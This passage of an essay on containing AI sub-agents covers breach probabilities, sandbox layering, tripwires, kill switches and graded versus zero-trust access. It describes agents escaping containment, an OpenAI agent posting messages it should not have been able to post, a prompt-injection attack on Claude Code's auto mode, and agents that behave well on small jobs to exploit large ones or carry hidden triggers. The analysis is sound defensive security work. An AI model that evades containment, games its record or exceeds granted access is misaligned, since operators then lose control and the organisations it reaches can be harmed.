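When q is above zero, a more reliable worker makes breaches rarer. In this example, making the worker twice as reliable reduces breaches about as much as making the boundary twice as good. The strong form of the zero-trust principle, that a worker's reliability makes no difference to safety, therefore holds for breaches only when q is zero.

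Reliability also changes how much evidence the company needs that the boundary will hold. Suppose it will accept an average loss of $1 per run from breaches. If it ignores the worker's reliability, it must assume p is 1, so q can be at most one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million escape attempts without a success. If p is 0.001, q can be as high as one in 100,000, and 300,000 attempts are enough. Even then, the result holds only for attackers no better than those in the test.

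It is hard to estimate p, since a single hostile web page may raise it close to 1 for every worker that reads the page. Workers also fail far more often on some kinds of work than on others. In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, agents overstepped in about 8% of runs. For a worker that reads strangers' text and can reach something valuable, the cautious choice is still to assume p is near 1.

The two probabilities may also move in opposite directions. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. If a new model halves p to 0.0005 but raises q tenfold to 0.01, the expected loss rises from $101 to about $500. An operator who looked only at the failure rate would think the new model was safer.

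deepy sees a related danger in improving security alone. OpenAI's proposed pause seems to last only until its security is good enough, not until there is a better answer on alignment. If so, a lower q could clear the way for more capable models without anyone having reduced p.

Breaches can be scattered or clustered at the same average q. If q is 0.001 because each failure has a small, independent chance of escaping containment, breaches will be scattered. But q could also be 0.001 because one boundary in a thousand has a hole that every determined worker finds. The expected loss is the same, but a company with that boundary would suffer repeated breaches until it closed the hole. The problem is worse if workers can leave each other notes, because only one of them has to find the hole.

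L_out is the least certain number. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of incident. AI systems have already broken out of containment and broken into other organisations' systems, while full escape and infiltration by an AI insider remain hypothetical. Losses so far don't include the worst cases, so an estimate of L_out based on them may be much too low.

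### Making a breach rarer and cheaper

The most direct way to lower q is to give the worker less to attack. A virtual machine for a worker that only runs scripts needs no display, sound or shared clipboard. Designers can also write the remaining parts in languages that rule out common memory errors, and prove properties of the smallest parts. Babcock and colleagues warn that programs in such languages usually call libraries written in unsafe ones, and that some computations can disturb the hardware.

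Layers help if they fail for different reasons. If a worker has a 3% chance of getting through each of two independent layers, it has a 0.09% chance of getting through both. Two layers on the same processor aren't fully independent, because one hardware flaw may compromise both. In Anthropic's Cowork, four of the six main isolation mechanisms depend on the virtual machine's own kernel. The other two are outside it and would still work if a worker took full control of the virtual machine. A worker's output can bypass the layers altogether, as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers showed. An orchestrator with broad access that follows a worker's advice is in much the same position as a gatekeeper.

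Separating workers from one another matters as much as separating them from the internet. One of Babcock and colleagues' 2016 requirements was that experiments running at the same time, or on the same hardware, have no way to communicate. Sub-agent workers should therefore share no storage they can write to. If they all need the same software packages, they can share a read-only store, as deepy recommends, and a process outside the sandboxes can add new packages. But a bug in a read-only service may make it writable, so a separate copy for each worker is safer where the company can afford it. When a job needs workers to build on each other's results, those results can go through the orchestrator in a restricted format.

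Physical separation can lower both q and L_out. The strictest version is an air gap, in which the machine has no network connection. Air gaps are expensive, and developers sometimes add a connection to get around a technical problem. They also don't suit most sub-agents, because the model runs on a provider's servers. A company can still run the workers' code on machines that hold no customer data, no lasting credentials and no route to its main network. A worker that escapes its sandbox is then on a nearly empty computer and needs a second breach to do much harm.

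The damage from a breach also depends on how soon someone stops it. One way to catch a breach early is to use a tripwire, a monitor that shuts a system down when it detects something abnormal. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) recommends tripwires based on how a program runs, such as intrusion detectors, because designing ones that read an AI's plans did not yet seem feasible. It also warns that developers may ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false alarms. Green describes something similar at OpenAI, where in late May 2026 an internal team saw an agent posting messages it should not have been able to post. The team did nothing until early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed a server.

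An operator must be able to stop a worker without relying on the worker or on any component that can refuse. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code's auto mode and got it to run a malicious program. According to Willison, Claude noticed the compromise in a few runs and tried to end the program, but auto mode blocked the command. An operator needs a switch outside the sandbox that cuts the network, cancels the worker's tokens and stops its machine. The operator should test this switch regularly on harmless workers.

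All of this takes time and money. After its incident, OpenAI accepted slower research to get stricter controls on its infrastructure. L_in also tends to rise, because useful agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. A developer that can't reduce the possible loss enough can decide not to deploy the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's blast radius too high for release. It expected to release similarly capable models more widely once defenders had strengthened critical systems and safeguards had matured.

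## Should workers be able to earn more freedom?

Many organisations give a new agent narrow access and widen it if the agent performs well. Supporters of graded trust think sub-agents should generally be given access this way. They argue that access should depend on the evidence about each worker, and that a system that ignores this evidence underuses good workers. Some of the zero-trust literature also supports this idea.

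### Trust that responds to evidence

The policy decision point in NIST's architecture uses a trust algorithm to turn information about a request into a decision. A singular algorithm evaluates each request by itself, while a contextual one also uses the subject's recent history. Rose and colleagues write that the algorithm should "ideally" be contextual. Suppose a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, but one day someone uses that officer's login to open more than 100. A singular algorithm approves every request because each is within the officer's role, but a contextual one may raise an alert.

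History can also spare people unnecessary checks. Rose and colleagues warn that a system becomes hard to use if it keeps asking people to log in again when their behaviour fits the usual pattern. But in all their examples, the system uses history to catch unusual behaviour and tighten access, never to grant wider permissions as a reward for a long period of good behaviour.

This kind of history works for sub-agents if the harness compares each worker with earlier workers doing the same job, because a worker that exists for five minutes has no usual pattern of its own. If mail readers normally make three tool calls and one makes 300, the harness can stop it.

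Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) go further in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which AI agents and people hand tasks to parties they may never have dealt with. An agent's reputation is its public, verifiable history, and whoever delegates a task decides how much trust that task requires. Less trusted agents work under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction, while those with a high reputation work with "minimal intervention". For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, an agent with a high enough reputation score can get standing permissions. In fields such as healthcare, a permission lasts only as long as the task and may need a person's approval. If an agent's score suddenly drops, the system cancels its tokens and those of any agents it delegated to.

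Tomašev and colleagues keep least privilege for every agent, whatever its reputation, so they agree with much of zero trust. But a standing permission is ambient authority, which zero-trust designs try to remove.

Many users already give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found, however, that users were much less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake.

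### What uniform strictness costs

A hypothetical company runs 10,000 small tasks a month. A person paid €40 an hour needs two minutes to review each one, so reviewing them all costs about €13,300. Each mistake costs €20. If the worker makes a mistake in one task out of 1,000, the review prevents €200 of losses. If it makes a mistake in one task out of ten, the review prevents €20,000. Full review saves money only for the less reliable worker, so the company should measure each worker's error rate and set the level of review accordingly. The example is favourable to graded trust because no mistake can cost more than €20.

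Strict rules can also push people towards unapproved tools. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes that refusing requests for agents "produces shadow adoption", in which employees connect agents that the company can't monitor and often can't switch off. Clinton blames most of this on approved routes being too slow.

Many Claude Code users bypass its permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing such commands, and many of those rules allowed practically anything. A strict boundary is less useful than a looser one if users switch it off. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode, its automatic approver, submit about 25% more code changes. But those users chose auto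 mode, Anthropic sells it, and more changes do not necessarily mean more useful work.

These are good reasons to match the boundary to the work, but a company can often do that without checking the worker's record. Anthropic provides a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended, without approval for each action. If the container neither holds nor can reach anything valuable, even a new worker can have this freedom. The worker's record matters only when it needs access that could do real damage.

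### Reputation needs a future

Employers rely on records partly because people want to protect their reputations. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studies this incentive in firms whose promises no court enforces. A firm can sell a poor product once at the price of a good one, but then all its customers leave. It stays honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the gain from cheating.

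In a simplified version, an honest seller earns a reward r per period, and cheating brings a one-time gain g but ends all future rewards. Let d be the weight the seller puts on the next period compared with this one, from 0 to just under 1. It is low if the seller is impatient or may soon be gone. The future rewards are worth

dr + d²r + d³r + … = dr/(1 − d),

so honesty pays if g ≤ dr/(1 − d).

| Situation | d | r | g | Value of future rewards | Does honesty pay? |
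|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to stay in business | 0.95 | 10 | 100 | 190 | Yes |
| May soon be gone | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 10 | No |
| May soon be gone, but earns far more | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes, just |
| Trusted with much larger sums | 0.95 | 20 | 1,000 | 380 | No |
| Deleted after this task | 0 | Any | 100 | 0 | No |

Klein and Leffler propose paying a price high enough to make future business worth protecting, as in the third row. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workers because people entrust them with precious metals. No price helps in the last row, which describes a typical sub-agent.

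An agent with a lasting account and memory might have future rewards to lose, but the formula also depends on the agent wanting them. Klein and Leffler assume that managers maximise wealth. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives as people do. Training might lead a model to behave as if it wanted future work, but then the designer is relying on the training.

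Klein and Leffler also assume that customers can identify each firm and that a firm caught cheating can't return under another name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, drop the assumption that cheaters can't return. They model agents that sell services, for instance over a blockchain, where a new identity costs little. An agent that cheats therefore loses only the cost of rebuilding its position, which weakens its incentive to be honest. A good reputation also attracts larger sums, which raises both the reward for honesty and the gain from cheating. In the fourth row of the table, the reward has doubled but the gain from cheating has grown tenfold.

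Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. With a deposit s, the simplified condition becomes g ≤ dr/(1 − d) + s, so a deposit of 100 would be enough even for an agent with no future. This could work for an agent from an outside supplier, because the supplier would lose the money, but not for a company's own sub-agents, because the company would be paying the deposit to itself.

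The model's developer does have future business to lose, so supporters of graded trust can reasonably point to the developer's reputation instead. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers, each worth 10 in future profits. If they all hear that it cheated one customer for a gain of 100, it stands to lose 10,000. This gives the developer a strong reason to make models that usually behave well, provided customers can tell whose model failed. Klein and Leffler note that if customers can't tell, the whole industry loses sales. Users of a multi-agent system see only the final answer, so the operator needs logs and verified identities to trace a failure to a particular model.

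However, the developer's incentive doesn't restrain an outside attacker. When a hostile web page redirects a worker, the attacker benefits and the developer's reputation suffers. The developer will try to make such attacks rarer, but it can't promise that none will succeed.

### A record can be evidence without being an incentive

*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) separates the incentive to keep a good reputation from the use of past behaviour to infer what someone is like. The second mechanism doesn't require a motive. For example, a long record of accurate readings is a good reason to use a thermometer, even though the thermometer has no incentive to be accurate. The same mechanism can therefore apply to a sub-agent that will never know it had a record.

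Suppose 90% of the available kinds of worker fail once in 10,000 runs and the other 10% fail once in 100. The company picks one kind at random, and it completes 500 runs without a failure. A good kind would do this with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951 and a poor kind with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company picked a poor kind falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.0066) / (0.1 × 0.0066 + 0.9 × 0.951) ≈ 0.08%.

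That is a large improvement for little effort. But if the bad 10% never fail on small jobs and do harm only on large ones, they are certain to complete the 500 runs. Good workers occasionally fail, so the chance that the company picked a bad one rises slightly, from 10% to 10.5%.

### Small jobs, then a large one

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) uses the term "value imbalance" for building a reputation in low-stakes exchanges and exploiting it in a high-stakes one. An agent can also build a misleading record without planning any betrayal. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. *MiniRep* (2026), which tests reputation scores in debates among models, supports this by describing agents'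 reliability as highly task-dependent. Separate records would stop an agent from getting access to the payroll because it translates well, but they wouldn't expose a worker that behaves well on small translations and sabotages an important one.

Raising the stakes slowly can expose some bad workers early. In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) model an employer who chooses the size of each project without knowing whether the employee will eventually betray it. If the stakes rise quickly, a dishonest employee waits to betray a bigger project. Ignoring any pay for honest work while waiting, it is worthwhile to wait one period if the stakes grow by a factor of more than 1/d, where d is the employee's discount factor. If d is 0.95, that is growth of about 5.3% per period, and going from €50 to €500,000 at that pace takes about 180 periods. Hua and Watson show that starting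 small and raising the stakes gradually makes cooperation possible whatever the mix of honest and dishonest employees.

Their method of raising limits slowly depends on the dishonest employee being impatient. It does not screen out a sabotaged model with a hidden trigger, which loses nothing by waiting. Nor does it screen out an outside attacker, who also loses nothing by leaving an honest worker alone until its limit goes up and then sending it a hostile email.

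By definition, an adequate boundary must hold for every possible worker, including one that behaves perfectly until it has earned all the access it can. A system with several levels of access is therefore only as safe as the most permissive level a worker can reach by behaving well.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) builds this limit into a design. When a user authorises an agent, the user fixes a ceiling B, the set of effects the agent may ever have under that authorisation. The agent starts with some part of B active, and this part can grow after good results or shrink after bad ones. If the system proposes a set of permissions P, the agent receives only P ∩ B, the permissions in both sets.

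They prove that no effect can go beyond the ceiling if an external monitor checks every action, never underestimates what an action will do, and is outside the agent's control. Evidence that the agent can produce itself, such as a passed test, may help decide how much of B is active, but it can't lower the worst case, because a bad agent could produce the same evidence. Only the user can replace the ceiling.

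The authorisation also lists which changes the agent can make without having it suspended. If the agent switches to a model or adds a tool that the list doesn't cover, the monitor suspends the authorisation, even if the next action is harmless. Moving to another phase of the work can also trigger a suspension. When a coding agent goes from testing a program to releasing it, its mistakes start to reach customers, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

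Changing an agent's model can change what the agent does. In November 2025, Anthropic moved an agent that helps with security incidents from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. The agent could read logs, post in the company's chat and draft documents. During an incident, it found the cause of the fault before the person on call had arrived and, for the first time, asked another agent to write a repair. Nothing in the old model's record had suggested it would do this. The limits still worked, because the repair couldn't go live until a person had reviewed it. Anthropic judged that the worst possible outcome was an uploaded code change containing a line from the logs, and later made such exchanges between agents a regular part of its response to incidents.

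The invoice system shows how an owner might deliberately widen a boundary. It pays up to €20,000 a day without a person's approval, and the company is considering raising the limit to €50,000. Staff have checked the last 3,000 payments above the current limit and found no errors, which suggests an error rate below about 0.1% on similar invoices. The higher limit would cut approvals from 40 a day to 10, saving an hour and a half a day at three minutes per approval.

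The record supports that forecast of ordinary errors, but the cap limits what an attacker could take. If a fraud could go unnoticed for five working days, the higher limit raises the possible loss from €100,000 to €250,000. The company should accept that limit only if it could bear the loss with the worst possible worker. Alternatively, it could have someone review the payments every two days, which would keep the possible loss at €100,000 even with the higher limit.

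Anthropic widened Claude Code's limits in a similar way in August 2026, when it began making auto mode the default. It tested the approver first and started with individual and team plans, while business customers on its largest plan could still choose. No individual agent had earned more freedom, because Anthropic's evidence was about the approver and the change applied to every new session on those plans. A session returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. The cap on loss is the weak point, since even the rules against sending secrets outside depend on the classifier.

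Withdrawing access has to be easier than granting it, but it doesn't have to be permanent. Cabral observes that even good products sometimes break, so no seller would survive if customers boycotted it permanently after one breakdown. After a wrong payment, the company could return to the €20,000 limit while it looks for the cause. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy that moves a running agent between levels of authority. The policy uses asymmetric thresholds so that an agent whose condition hovers around one threshold doesn't keep switching levels.

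This compromise includes much of what supporters of graded trust want. Workers' past results determine which one gets the job, how closely people supervise it and how much of the permitted access it has at any time. The owner can even raise the limit for a whole class of tasks based on those results. The remaining disagreement is about access that could cause a loss the company can't bear. A supporter of graded trust would eventually give that access to a worker with a long enough record, while zero trust would require the company to reduce the possible loss first.
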